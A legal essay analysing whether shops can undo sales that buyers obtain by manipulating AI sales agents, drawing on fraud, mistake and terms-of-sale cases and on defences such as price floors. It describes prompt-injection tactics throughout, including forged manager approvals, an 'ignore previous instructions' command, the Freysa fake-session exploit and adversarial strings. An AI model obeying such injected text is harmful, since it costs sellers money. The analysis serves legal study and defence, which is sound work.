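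The High Court of Australia applied similar reasoning to a cash machine in *Kennison v Daire* (1986). According to study notes on StudentVIP, the accused had closed his bank account but kept his card, which he later used to withdraw $200. The machine was offline and couldn't check whether he had an account. The bank had programmed it, when offline, to pay up to $200 to anyone with a card and the right PIN. He argued that the bank had therefore consented to the withdrawal. The court disagreed and upheld his conviction for larceny, because the bank had agreed to pay people who had accounts and did not consent to fraud by programming the machine in a way that made it easy.

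The judges in *Kennison* added that the machine could not itself give the bank's consent. Read broadly, that would cast doubt on every automated sale and conflict with UETA and similar statutes, which let software make contracts for its owner. A narrower reading avoids the conflict by treating the owner as consenting in advance to a class of transactions, which the machine then carries out. The accused in *Kennison* knew that his withdrawal was outside that class. The buyer of the £1,000 machine couldn't see the 10% limit and may not have known that the purchase was outside it. *Kennison* is therefore much more useful against a buyer who forged an approval than against one who only haggled.

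Finding a fault differs from causing one, even when the sums are enormous. In *Moore v R* (2016), an Australian bank had mistakenly let a customer overdraw his account almost without limit, and he spent about two million dollars. Stacks Law Firm recounts that he was sentenced to four and a half years and served five months before getting bail. He hadn't deceived anyone at the bank, so the prosecution relied on a New South Wales statute that extends "deception" to causing a computer to make a response that the person is not authorised to cause. The appeal court acquitted him, in large part because the bank's terms provided for overdrawn accounts.

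Under the UK's Fraud Act 2006, the prosecution needn't show that a false statement fooled anybody. Section 2 makes it an offence to dishonestly make a false representation, intending to make a gain or cause a loss. Under section 2(5), a person can make a representation by submitting it to a system or device designed to receive or respond to communications, "with or without human intervention". The offence is complete once the person makes the representation, so a buyer who poses as the shop's manager could commit it even if the agent refuses him.

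The Act creates a crime and doesn't say what happens to the contract, but an English civil judge considered the same point in *Renault UK v FleetPro* (2007). Renault offered a discount to members of an airline pilots' association, and a company used it to order cars through Renault's computer system for people who were not members. The judge saw no objection in principle to treating a fraudulent statement made to a machine as one made to its owner, provided the owner had set up the machine to handle the order differently if it received the truth. This is sensible, because a shop should not lose its protection against fraud when it replaces its clerks with software.

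The proviso is easy to apply to a checkout that gives a discount only to members. It is harder to apply to a language model, which might have agreed to £200 anyway. But the owner can run the conversation again, which was never possible with a human clerk. Suppose the agent sells at £200 in 60 out of 100 runs with the lie and in 5 out of 100 without it. That would be good evidence that the lie made the difference. The test depends on how closely the copy matches the original agent, though, and the owner may no longer have access to the same version of the model.

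### The gambler who wanted the cards turned

Some buyers manipulate an agent without saying anything plainly false. The closest case is *Ivey v Genting Casinos* (UK Supreme Court, 2017). Phil Ivey, a professional gambler, won about £7.7 million over two days in August 2012 at Crockfords, a London casino. He was playing Punto Banco, a form of baccarat in which skill normally makes no difference.

The pattern on the backs of the cards differed slightly between the two long edges. Ivey and a companion, Cheung Yin Sun, pretended to be superstitious and got the croupier to turn the most valuable cards one way and the rest the other way. They also asked the casino to keep using the same cards and to shuffle them by machine, which did not rotate them. They could then tell from the edge of the next card whether it was likely to be valuable. The casino returned Ivey's stake but refused to pay his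 winnings, so he sued.

Ivey lost because the court held that he had broken an implied term against cheating, which both sides accepted was part of their contract. Although he had not touched the cards, Lord Hughes wrote that he "took positive steps to fix the deck" by directing a croupier who didn't know what her actions meant. Ivey would have had a much better case if he had merely noticed that some cards had uneven backs.

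In 2016 a federal judge in New Jersey refused to let Ivey keep his winnings from the same technique, but on narrower grounds. The judge rejected the casino's fraud claim but ordered Ivey and Cheung to repay about $10 million because their method broke the state's gambling rules and therefore their contract with the casino. The parties settled during the appeal.

Ivey's conduct closely resembles the manipulation of a chatbot. The croupier was free to refuse his requests and agreed to them all, but Ivey relied on her not understanding why he made them. The British customer had a similar purpose in spending an hour talking about percentages and feigning admiration. But the legal position differs because Ivey was already playing a game with an implied rule against cheating when he asked for the cards to be turned. A shopper has no contract with the shop until the sale, and English law does not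 impose a general duty to bargain in good faith. *Ivey* is therefore persuasive on what counts as engineering a result, but it does not by itself give a shop a claim.

The decision also changed the English test for dishonesty. The trial judge had believed that Ivey didn't regard his method as cheating. The Supreme Court said this made no difference, because the standard is that of ordinary decent people, applied to the facts as the defendant believed them to be. So a shopper who thinks it is acceptable to trick a chatbot cannot use that opinion as a defence to fraud. He could still argue that ordinary decent people agree with him. They may well agree about a one-dollar Tahoe that nobody expected to receive, but probably not about £8,000 of goods from a small business.

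### Did the code allow it?

Many cryptocurrency traders argue that a machine's owner has consented to whatever the machine does, a view they call "code is law". American prosecutors have tested this argument in several criminal cases, with mixed results.

In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg traded with himself to inflate the price of a token belonging to Mango Markets, an automated trading platform. He then used his holdings as collateral to take out about $110 million in cryptocurrency that other users had deposited. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* reports that a jury convicted him of wire fraud, commodities fraud and market manipulation in 2024. In 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian acquitted him of wire fraud and set aside the other two convictions, holding that prosecutors had brought those charges in the wrong district.

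On wire fraud, the judge reasoned that Eisenberg had not stated anything untrue. The platform measured the market value of his collateral automatically, and it had no terms of service requiring him to repay. It had only a button marked "borrow", which in the judge's view could as easily have read "access collateral". Prosecutors appealed, arguing in a December 2025 brief that "borrow" has its ordinary meaning and that Mango's user guide told borrowers to pay interest. They also compared the platform's algorithm to the programs banks use to approve loans. There appears to be no ruling on the appeal yet.

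The decision is narrower than "code is law" suggests. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) notes that what a platform's code permits can shape what its users expect of each other, but the judge did not treat this as relevant to Eisenberg's conduct on other trading platforms. A buyer could do something comparable to a shop by setting up a website with false prices for the shop's agent to find, and what the agent's own software permits would not excuse that.

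The second case concerned two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, who took about $25 million from automated traders on the Ethereum blockchain in roughly 12 seconds in April 2023. *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026) explains how. The brothers targeted "sandwich" bots, which profit by placing trades just before and after somebody else's order, and lured them with eight bait transactions. The bots' trades went into a block, a batch of transactions that was supposed to stay hidden until a participant called a validator had committed to it by signing a summary. The brothers' validator signed a summary with two important fields set to zero. Software called a relay failed to check those fields and released the block's contents, and the brothers substituted their own trades.

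The first trial ended without a verdict. Bloomberg Law's *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict* (2025) reports that the jury deliberated for three days after a highly technical three-week trial. According to DL News, one dispute was whether the brothers could be guilty without knowing that their conduct was illegal. Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both men of all charges on 16 November 2026, so there will be no second trial.

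Clarke held that wire fraud requires a material misrepresentation and that the false fields "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient". The relay would have released the block whatever those fields contained. She described Ethereum as a "highly adversarial environment with no terms of use" and accepted that the scheme may have frustrated the spirit of the software. She did not decide whether the brothers had committed some other crime.

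Both judges looked for a false statement that mattered and found none, on systems that had no terms of use. Neither held that people may keep whatever they can get a program to hand over. A shop selling machines usually has terms, and the ordinary law of sale also applies. Clarke's reasoning would help the buyer of the £1,000 machine if the buyer's lies made no difference to the agent, but would count against the buyer if a forged approval led the agent to agree. An acquittal does not settle who should keep the money, because it means only that the prosecution failed to prove a crime.

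A Manhattan jury was less receptive to this kind of defence in October 2026. Law360's *Cyber Consultant Convicted Of $53M Uranium Finance Heist* reports that the jury took about two hours to convict a Maryland man of fraud and money laundering over the taking of more than $53 million from a cryptocurrency exchange. Before trial, he had argued that he did nothing malicious with the exchange's code, according to Law360's *No Hack Involved In Alleged $53M Crypto Heist, Judge Hears*. The main charge was computer fraud, and his lawyers told the jury that he had not "damaged" the exchange. The verdict may not last, since a jury also convicted Eisenberg before the judge overturned that verdict.

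Computer-misuse law is an uncertain remedy for a shop with a chatbot. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, mostly covers access without permission, which the Supreme Court compared in 2021 to passing through a closed gate. Khanna, in *Ignore Prior Instructions*, argues that somebody who hides instructions on a web page for an AI agent to read does not pass through any gate. A customer who types into a public chat window has an even stronger defense, because the shop has invited him to type there. Khanna compares prompt injection to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a box meant for a name, for example. Lawyers generally treat SQL injection as unlawful, but the comparison is imperfect because a chatbot's box is meant for requests of every kind.

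English law may be stricter. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager sent his former employer about five million emails, most of which appeared to come from its human resources manager. The High Court held that a business with an email address consents to receive emails, but not ones sent to disrupt its system. A court might say that a shop likewise consents to customers' questions and offers, but not to messages faked to look as if they came from its own staff.

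### When the owner invites manipulation

The owner's consent can also make a trick harmless. In November 2024 the creators of an AI agent called Freysa gave it control of a pot of cryptocurrency, instructed it never to pay the money out, and challenged the public to get it to do so. Players paid a fee for each message, and most of each fee went into the pot. The fees rose as the game went on. After 481 failed attempts, one player sent a message that purported to start a new session. In it, the player said that Freysa's function for sending money was for receiving it, and offered a donation. Freysa "accepted" the donation and paid out about $47,000.

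That message was as false as a forged approval from a shop's manager, but the player defrauded nobody, because the organisers had published the rules, wanted people to try such things and charged them for trying. The journalists who emptied Claudius's vending machine had a similar excuse, since the trial was meant to find out what would happen.

A shop that installs a haggling bot invites its customers only to haggle. They may ask for less than the listed price and pretend to lose interest, but it is hard to see how the invitation covers impersonating the shop's staff. A shop that offered a prize for outwitting its bot would have a much weaker complaint, especially if it never said which methods were banned. Even games have limits, as Ivey shows, and a Freysa player who stole the password to the pot could hardly claim to have won.

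### Three ways to a £200 machine

In case (a), the buyer merely persisted and made no misrepresentation, so the owner has to rely on the law of mistake, where her case depends largely on what he knew. He would answer that he asked and the shop agreed, which is a strong answer if he honestly believed that the agent was free to bargain.

The answer is weaker if he was doing something other than bargaining. Suppose a buyer knows that a long conversation can make an agent lose track of its goals, as Claudius perhaps did, and sends hundreds of pointless messages until the agent stops applying its price limit. He has not lied, but he has arranged the agent's failure much as Ivey arranged the cards. American courts could find that his fault caused the owner's mistake. An English court would probably treat his conduct as evidence that he knew she never meant to sell at that price.

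In case (b), he claimed that another shop had offered him the machine for less. Courts tolerate some lies in negotiations, particularly about what a person is willing to pay. In *Vernon v Keys*, an English case from the early nineteenth century, a buyer falsely said that his partners would not go above a certain price, and the seller could not sue him for it. In *United States v. Weimert* (2016), a federal appeals court similarly overturned the fraud conviction of a bank executive who had misled both sides of a property sale about each other's negotiating positions. People expect such bluffing and discount it.

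A buyer who falsely says "I can't pay more than £200" is probably safe, but one who falsely says "the shop across town will sell it to me for £200" is not, because a rival's offer is a fact about the outside world. In *Kabatchnick v. Hanover-Elm Building Corp.* (1952), the highest court in Massachusetts held that a tenant could sue for deceit after the landlord invented an offer from somebody else to get the tenant to agree to a higher rent. The buyer of the machine told the same kind of lie to get a lower price.

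The buyer could reply that the rival quote was real, in which case he should be able to name the shop. He could also say that the agent would have given him the discount anyway, which the owner can test by running the conversation again without the quote. Or he could argue that his lie should have been irrelevant, because the owner had forbidden discounts above 10% whatever her rivals charged. But the legal question is what actually led to the agreement, even if the agent should have ignored it. The owner has a good case for setting the sale aside if she can prove that the quote was false and that it influenced the agent.

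Causing the error by lying might even be a crime. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), which White discusses in a newsletter, the US Supreme Court confirmed that a person can commit fraud by inducing someone to enter a contract with a material lie, even if he doesn't intend to leave the victim worse off overall. An English prosecutor could rely on section 2 of the Fraud Act. Prosecutors in either country would probably take little interest in one discounted machine.

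In case (c), where he posed as the shop's manager, the owner's claim is very strong. The message contained a false statement of fact, that the manager had approved £200. He knew this was false and sent the message because he expected it to work. Her claim also doesn't depend on the size of the discount. Colin Fraser's 7% off a Chevrolet was too believable to suggest a pricing error, but if he had tried to buy the car, the dealer could have pointed to his posing as its manager.

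The buyer might argue that no human employee would have believed him, or that the shop should have made its managers log in. *Redgrave* and the Restatement's lenient treatment of careless victims count against both arguments. He might say it was a joke, but that is hard to reconcile with paying and demanding delivery. Or he might say that the agent's software permitted it, but the court in *Kennison* rejected that argument, and the cryptocurrency acquittals don't help him because his lie had an effect.

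A bare command is harder to classify as a misrepresentation than a forged approval, because a command is neither true nor false. The engineer told Nibble's chatbot to ignore its previous instructions and sell him a mattress for £500. If that had worked, the shop would have struggled to identify a misrepresentation. But a customer who formats his command to look as if it came from the shop's own system is implying something false about who wrote it, and section 2(5) of the Fraud Act expressly covers anything that implies a representation. If the command is not disguised, the shop would probably have to rely on mistake, using it as evidence that the customer knew the agent was not supposed to agree.

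The person who benefits from a trick may not be the one who played it. If somebody obtains a discount code by forgery and posts it online, a shopper who uses it in good faith has deceived nobody. Under section 164, the shop generally cannot set aside his purchase because of another person's lie if he had no reason to know of it and has paid or otherwise relied on the deal. The shop may still be able to plead mistake.

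### The seller who chose a weak negotiator

A buyer in any of these cases could say that hard bargaining is lawful, and that a shop which lets a weak negotiator set its prices should accept the results. An employer can't cancel a sale because her salesman was shy. She saved money by not hiring a better one, as did an owner who chose a cheap model.

This is a good argument in case (a). Sellers would have little reason to choose their agents carefully if they could cancel every sale in which the agent did badly, and honest hagglers would never know whether they had a deal. It also explains why feigned anger or admiration should not normally be enough to undo a sale. False compliments are strictly false statements, since the state of a man's mind is, as an English judge remarked, "as much a fact as the state of his digestion". But few street-market bargains would be safe if courts undid sales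 because of them.

The argument fails in cases (b) and (c) because a weak negotiator concedes too much on the information she has, whereas these buyers supplied false information. An employer accepts the risk that her salesman will negotiate badly, but she doesn't agree to let customers forge her instructions to him. The law has always protected victims who were easy to fool as well as those who weren't.

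One way to separate the two is to ask whether the buyer's method would still work if the other side understood it. A tired salesman can know that a customer is wearing him down and still give in. Ivey's croupier would have stopped turning the cards if she had known the reason, and an agent that recognised an approval as the customer's forgery should have ignored it. The invented quote also fails this test.

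The test works less well for methods that bypass the agent's judgement. Researchers have published strings of apparent gibberish that make some language models comply with requests they would otherwise refuse. A buyer who pastes in such a string tells no lie and offers no reason to lower the price, and the agent might comply even if it could describe what the string was for. This is closer to using the slug in the vending machine than to bargaining. A person who uses a slug also tells no lie, but still takes the cigarette without paying for it.

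## Can sellers protect themselves in advance?

The owner of the £1,000 machine could have avoided most of her dispute by changing her shop's terms or its checkout before the sale. Terms are easy to change but don't always protect the seller. English courts have twice made betting companies pay seven-figure winnings that the companies thought their terms excluded.

### What a shop's terms can say

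Many online shops state that an order is only an offer, which the shop accepts when it dispatches the goods. If that clause works, the owner is not yet bound by a contract when she discovers the £200 sale the next morning. She doesn't have to prove a mistake or what the buyer knew, so the clause protects her even against an honest haggler. She must return his money, and he is also free to change his mind before dispatch.

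The clause only delays acceptance. If the warehouse software sends out the machine within the hour, the shop has accepted the order before the owner wakes up. The clause is also little use for downloads or anything else supplied at once. The shop's messages can undermine it too, as the Singapore printer seller's emails headed "Successful Purchase Confirmation" would have done. An AI sales agent might tell a buyer that the deal is final, and a court could give that more weight than a standard clause the buyer never read. German law also strikes down standard terms that give a business an unreasonably long or vague period in which to accept.

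A shop's terms can let it cancel for obvious error even after a contract has formed. Paddy Power's terms let it correct obvious errors and void the bets affected. The judge in James Longley's case thought this fair because it deprived Longley only of a windfall. The same judge thought the general law required a shop to prove that the customer actually knew of the error. In England, the clause's main advantage is that it could let a shop cancel without that proof, because "obvious" suggests asking what a reasonable customer would have noticed. Quoine, the cryptocurrency exchange, had no such right in its contracts.

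A price that a buyer has haggled for may not look like an error, especially if the shop advertises its agent as willing to bargain. The shop could instead define an error as any price below a floor it recorded before the sale. Such an error is easier to prove, but the definition is harder to defend as fair because it lets the shop cancel a bargain the customer had no reason to doubt.

A shop can also announce that its chatbot has no power to agree prices. Apparent authority depends on the buyer's reasonable belief, so a prominent notice beside the chat window should normally prevent it. Such a notice would have suited the small British shop, whose chatbot was there to answer questions. It would do little for a shop that installed its agent to haggle, because it would contradict the agent's purpose. That shop could instead say that no price is final until the checkout confirms it.

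Consumer law restricts all these clauses. Under the *Consumer Rights Act 2015*, a term does not bind a British consumer if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance in the parties' rights to the consumer's detriment. The Act also requires terms to be in plain language. A separate common law rule, which also protects business customers, governs whether a term became part of the contract. The more onerous or unusual the term, the more the business must do to draw attention to it.

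Notices about a chatbot's authority are open to a more specific objection. *Schedule 2 Consumer contract terms which may be regarded as unfair*, part of the Act, lists terms that limit a trader's duty to honour its agents' commitments. The Irish Statute Book's *Consumer Rights Act 2022* (2022) has the same item. A shop could argue that software is not legally an agent, but relying on this would be unwise. Knights' *CMA publishes guidance on the use of agentic AI*, a law firm's summary, quotes the British consumer regulator as telling businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent just as they are for an employee.

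The Schedule lists terms that *may* be unfair, so a court still has to apply the general test. A notice that customers see before they start chatting should have a good chance of passing, because they then know who can make promises. A clause deep in the small print that takes back a promise already made is much more likely to be found unfair.

### Two jackpots that the operators had to pay

On 26 January 2018 Andrew Green played a blackjack game on the bookmaker Betfred's mobile app for about five hours. It then showed winnings of £1,722,500.24, and Betfred's staff congratulated him when he rang. CMS's *What the High Court summary judgment in the Green V Betfred case* explains that the game marked some cards with trophies, and a player who got enough of them won a jackpot of 7,777 times his side bet. The chance of winning the jackpot was meant to be about one in 545,000, but Green won it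 three times. The software failed to clear old trophies before adding new ones, so the jackpot became more likely the longer he played. Neither he nor Betfred knew of the fault.

Betfred refused to pay, relying on its general terms, a software licence that Green had accepted in 2013, and the game's rules. In April 2021 Mrs Justice Foster ruled for Green without a full trial. Mayer Brown's *Do exclusions of liability work online?* (2021) reports that Betfred said it would not appeal.

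The clauses failed first because of their wording. According to DLA Piper's *Green -v- Betfred* (2021), one of the general terms did not deal with unpaid winnings, and another moved from copyright to software interruptions to viruses. Betfred also relied on the word "malfunction", which it had not defined. Foster thought the word naturally meant a detectable breakdown, whereas the game had "functioned apparently flawlessly".

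She also held that the clauses were not part of the contract, because Betfred had buried them in long, repetitive documents and had not reminded Green of a licence he last saw more than four years earlier. Even if they had been part of it, they would have been too obscure to be fair. Betfred also argued that both sides had been mistaken about the odds, but this argument failed because the error was Betfred's own fault and the parties had already performed the contract.

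Foster's reading of "malfunction" is a problem for shops with AI sales agents. A language model can generate text agreeing to an 80% discount without anything having broken down. A clause that covers only malfunctions may therefore not protect the shop. RPC's *High Court denies applicability of an exclusion clause* (2021) stresses that businesses can still exclude liability to consumers if they do so clearly, fairly and prominently.

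Paddy Power relied on different clauses, but they did not protect it either. On 18 October 2020 Corrine Durber was playing its online game Wild Hatter when she reached a jackpot wheel, which stopped at the Monster Jackpot of £1,097,132.71. Paddy Power paid her the Daily Jackpot of £20,265.14, because its random number generator had selected that prize. The game's supplier had accidentally swapped the two jackpots in the display software on 1 September, and the error had also affected 13 other customers. A Paddy Power witness called it a "fairly minor display issue". The judge rejected that description because £1 million would change most people's lives.

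In *Corrine Peal Durber v PPB Entertainment Limited*, Mr Justice Ritchie (2025) held that Durber had won the jackpot shown on her screen, despite a clause providing that the random number generator decided every result and that Paddy Power's records prevailed over the customer's screen. He reasoned that, under the rules of the game, players spun the wheel "to determine" which jackpot they would win, and Paddy Power's terms gave those rules priority.

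Another clause excluded liability for "systems or communications errors" and allowed the company to void the play. The judge decided that the clause did not cover this error, because the software had done what a person had mistakenly programmed it to do. A similar clause elsewhere in the terms mentioned human errors separately, and he resolved the doubt in the customer's favour.

He added that both clauses would have failed anyway. They were in the middle of 45 pages, the index did not list them, and the section containing them was headed Part B although its text referred to it as Part E. Paddy Power had lost the terms that Durber accepted in 2011 and could not show that it had told her about the 2020 version. He also considered both clauses unfair under the Act. No appeal appears to have followed.

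One step in his reasoning is questionable. He called the exclusion clause onerous partly because nobody had tested the display for 48 days, but whether a clause is onerous surely depends on what it permits, not on how careless the company later was. Even so, a judge could be similarly unsympathetic to the small print of a shop that never tested its AI sales agent.

Ritchie suggested milder protections. A clause could withhold only the excess caused by an error, which would have left Durber with £20,265.14. Or the rules could require the company to validate large wins before paying them. Camelot, then the operator of Britain's National Lottery, had rules of that kind and won a case in which a player claimed £1 million. The Court of Appeal upheld the decision in 2024. A coding fault had put two matching numbers on the player's screen, but the game left them unhighlighted and displayed a £10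 win. Camelot's rules explained how it determined wins, and customers had to accept significant updates to the rules after seeing a summary. The trial judge suspected, though, that a clause cancelling a £1 million win clearly displayed on the screen would be unusual.

A shop could tell buyers, next to the quoted price, that a member of staff checks every discount above 10% before the shop accepts the order. This notice is much easier to defend than a clause that cancels the discount afterwards, because buyers know from the start that they don't yet have a deal.

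Terms might also settle whose knowledge counts when the buyer uses an AI agent. The shop could make the buyer responsible for every message his agent writes to obtain a price. But in *Spreadex v Cochrane* (2012), an English court refused to enforce a clause that treated a customer as having authorised every trade on his account, after a child used it and ran up large losses. The clause was in a 49-page agreement that the customer could open but did not have to.

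A buyer whose agent clicked through the checkout can also complain that he never had a realistic chance to read the terms. Patel (2026), in *Contracting By Agent*, thinks this could strengthen an argument that the terms are unconscionable. But an AI agent can read 49 pages in seconds, and almost no human shopper will read that much. If the agent noticed a harsh clause and told its user, he would find it hard to argue that nobody had warned him.

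### How stock markets cancel bad trades

Stock markets can deal with pricing errors more quickly. Their rules let officials cancel a trade if its price was too far from the market, whatever the buyer knew.

FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers, has a rule for trades made away from the exchanges, *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities*, and Nasdaq has a similar rule for trades on its own exchange. For a share worth more than $50 traded outside normal market hours, FINRA's threshold is 6% from a reference price, usually the last sale price. If the last sale was at $100, a sale at $94 or less qualifies as clearly erroneous, although officials may also consider other factors, such as a fault in a trading system or news about the company. They generally act within 30 minutes of learning of the trade, and the losing party can usually appeal.

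A marketplace for AI agents could adopt the same idea if its users agreed to it when they joined. For example, it could let a seller cancel any sale at less than half the registered list price by complaining within an hour. The seller of the £1,000 machine could then cancel the £200 sale, if a person or a piece of software noticed the error in time. The seller would not have to prove what either agent knew, and the short deadline would protect anyone who later bought the machine from the first buyer.

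The threshold would have to be far wider than 6%, because ordinary shops give larger discounts every day. Used or unique goods may also have no reliable reference price, and a seller could register an inflated one to keep the option of cancelling. Honest buyers would sometimes lose genuine clearance bargains unless sellers had to mark such sales in advance. The rule would not catch somebody like Colin Fraser, who posed as a car dealer's manager to get 7% off, so the marketplace would need a separate rule against deception. The marketplace should also let somebody with no stake in a trade decide whether to cancel it. Quoine reversed B2C2's sales itself, although its own mistake had led to them and it was the main trader on its exchange.

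American stock markets have since come to rely more on prevention. After the "flash crash" of May 2010, they introduced price bands, which prevent trades too far from recent prices. Nasdaq described its experience with the bands in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022), published by the SEC, the American securities regulator, and argued that they could offer better protection than cancelling trades afterwards. It largely stopped reviewing trades made within the bands during market hours. This also gave traders more certainty, because such trades would nearly always stand.

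### Draft terms for businesses

Businesses that trade regularly with each other can agree in advance what happens when their software goes wrong. The European Law Institute (ELI), which develops proposals for law reform, is drafting model terms for this purpose with UNCITRAL. The version of 28 May 2026 is a working draft that the institute's governing bodies have not approved.

The *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) start from the rule that a business bears the legal effects of what its own system does, then offer four options for an "unexpected outcome".

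| Option | Does the unexpected act bind the business that used the system? | What must that business do? |
|---|---|---|
| A | No | Nothing further |
| B | Yes, unless both parties agree to release it | Object promptly, on the ground that it could not reasonably have expected the act |
| C | No, unless it chooses to accept the act | Give prompt notice of its choice |
| D | No, provided it gives notice | Give prompt notice, or the act binds it |

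The parties can also choose what "unexpected" means. It may cover acts outside the purposes or limits in their contract, acts the parties could not reasonably have expected, or acts that depart from limits the user gave the system in accordance with the contract.

Suppose a manufacturer sells the £1,000 machine to another company under these terms, and its agent ignores the 10% limit. Under the last definition and option A, the £200 sale does not bind the manufacturer, even if the buyer was honest and had no reason to suspect a mistake. This result is far more generous to the seller than Article 8 of the Model Law, which protects such a buyer. The draft partly offsets this advantage by requiring each party to match its system's settings to the limits stated in the contract. A careful buyer would insist that the contract state the permitted range of discounts.

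Options C and D also let a business keep an unexpected deal that turns out well and reject one that turns out badly, so the deadline for giving notice matters a great deal. Option B's weakness is that a buyer that forged an approval could refuse to release the seller, because the draft has no special rule for a party that provoked the unexpected act. The seller could still rely on the ordinary law of fraud, which the draft leaves in place.

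Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner wrote these terms for businesses and acknowledge that a consumer version would have to take account of the rules on unfair terms, so a small shop that sells to consumers could not safely copy option A onto its website.

### Checks outside the conversation

Technical limits are more dependable because they can stop the sale. The simplest is a price floor in ordinary code. The AI sales agent can propose any price, but the checkout compares it with a minimum the agent cannot change. If the floor is £900, the checkout rejects £200 however persuasive the buyer was. Similarly, in Anthropic's experimental shop, a required procedure for checking costs helped more than an AI supervisor did.

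A price floor changes the legal position even if a dispute arises. Rejecting an offer below the floor warns the buyer that the shop has not agreed to his price. If a bug later lets a £200 sale through, the owner can show the price she meant to enforce and argue that the failure was isolated, much as the Lexus dealer did with its misprinted advertisement. But if the agent had already written that £200 was agreed, and the buyer had replied that he accepted, he could argue that they made a contract before he reached the checkout. The shop therefore also needs a clear term that no sale exists until a later step, such as dispatch.

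A seller that leaves out such an easy check has a weaker case for release. If the seller relied only on a written instruction to restrain the language model that set its prices, an American court might well decide that the seller had taken the risk of a mistake. The seller would also find it harder to meet Article 8's expectation condition. The Lexus dealer at least had a routine for checking proofs. No court appears to have decided the point for an AI sales agent. The missing check should matter much less if the buyer forged an approval.

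Testing can also support the seller's case. Desai and Riedl mention a business whose AI customer service quoted wrong prices. Its owner honoured the quotations and kept testing the software to prevent more errors. A seller with records of such tests could argue that it had not ignored the risk of a later error.

Shops can control discount codes in much the same way. The agent asks the shop's system for a code, and the system issues one only if the discount is within the rules. A code that the agent makes up then won't work at the checkout, as the British customer discovered. A valid code is good evidence that the shop authorised the discount. The shop should also limit how often customers can use each code, or one mistake may affect thousands of orders.

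Requiring human approval above a threshold is useful for expensive goods and unusual discounts. Patel recommends confirmation at high-risk points in a transaction. The approval has to come through a staff login, because a buyer could forge one typed into the chat. Human approval also creates a legal risk. If an employee sees the £200 price and clicks "approve", the owner can no longer say that only a machine agreed to it. She might show that the employee misread the figure, but if the employee approves hundreds of discounts an hour without looking, she is in a worse position than if no human had been involved.

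In some payment protocols for AI agents, such as Google's Agent Payments Protocol, the buyer cryptographically signs a mandate authorising either a particular basket of goods or a purchase within stated limits. The signature makes it hard for him to deny giving that authority, or for anyone to alter its terms unnoticed. If he signed for the machine at £200, he presumably saw the price, which matters where the law requires actual knowledge of a mistake. But if he only authorised his agent to spend up to £1,000, the signature doesn't show whether he knew of the £200 offer.

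A mandate doesn't prove that the price was right. If the shop's system also signs the £200 basket, the buyer has strong evidence that the shop's software accepted it, so the shop should check its price floor before signing. Payment approval, as Patel points out, shows that the payment system recognised the transaction, but not that the buyer agreed to all the seller's terms.

Finally, the shop should keep the transcript together with the terms and settings that applied at the time. Patel advises businesses to log the user's instructions separately from the system's inferences, and the merchant's terms separately from the agent's acceptance. These records could show whether the buyer lied, whether the agent invented the discount and whether the customer saw the shop's notice. Paddy Power's missing 2011 contract shows why the shop should also keep old versions of its terms. But the shop should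 not declare its records conclusive. Ritchie objected to such a clause because it stopped customers from proving that the company's system was wrong.

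## Who should bear the loss?

The owner of the £1,000 machine loses £700 compared with her lowest authorised price if the £200 sale stands, and the buyer loses a bargain if it doesn't. Her AI sales agent has no money to compensate either of them. Rasmusen (2004), in *Agency Law and Contract Formation*, similarly assumes that human agents who make bad contracts can't cover the loss, because they are often too poor or have fled, which leaves the employer and the person who dealt with the agent to bear it.

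Legal theories about software do not settle whether its owner or the buyer should pay. Chopra and White, in *Artificial Agents*, point out that if courts treat the software as a mere tool, its owner pays even for erratic behaviour, though she may recover the money from its designer. Under the objective theory or the law of agency, she can often avoid paying. Making the software a legal person would let the buyer sue it directly, which they consider unnecessary. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, also think that attributing the software's acts to people achieves the practical aims of such proposals. Chopra and White accept that the choice of theory depends on who ought to carry the risk, so that must be decided before choosing a theory.

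### Why the seller should pay

The owner chose the software, wrote its instructions and could test it over thousands of conversations, whereas a customer sees only one. Rasmusen describes a similar case from the American Civil War. In 1863 an agent bought 144 bales of cotton at 40 cents a pound. His employer had told him to pay an average of 30 cents and not to take ownership before delivery, but the seller knew nothing of these instructions. Ninety bales burned before anyone could ship them. The US Supreme Court made the employer pay because the seller could not practically have checked the agent's authority. The buyer of the machine likewise couldn't see the 10% limit on discounts.

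Ayres and Balkin (2024) give a more general reason in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. Many legal rules depend on intent, and a business could escape them by handing the work to software, which has no intentions. Ayres and Balkin would therefore judge the software's conduct by objective standards, such as reasonable care, and hold the people who use it responsible. A business should not owe its customers less care because it has replaced a clerk with a program, and it can't object that it didn't know what its program had agreed to. Otherwise a shop could buy the cheapest model and leave its customers to bear the consequences of the model's faults.

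Seng and Tan (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Agents*, likewise treat such software as an extension of the business's own acts. Ayres and Balkin would also hold designers responsible for misuse they could have foreseen, so the shop's supplier might bear part of the loss.

The same reasoning limits what a buyer can claim. In case (d), where the buyer's own AI agent dealt with the seller, he could not object that he was asleep when it forged the manager's approval. Ayres and Balkin also discuss a person who writes a prompt to get defamatory material about a public figure out of a chatbot. Whether or not the material is true, they would treat that purpose as "actual malice", the state of mind that American law requires for such a libel claim. A buyer who writes a message to make an agent misprice a machine shows his purpose just as clearly.

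### Why a manipulator should not keep the bargain

In *Mistake, Disclosure, Information, and the Law of Contracts*, Kronman (1978) argues that the risk of a mistake should fall on whichever party could have prevented it more easily. That is usually the party who made the mistake, because she can check her own figures. But if the other party knows about the mistake, he can prevent the loss just by speaking up. A buyer who forged an approval message could have prevented the loss even more easily by not writing it.

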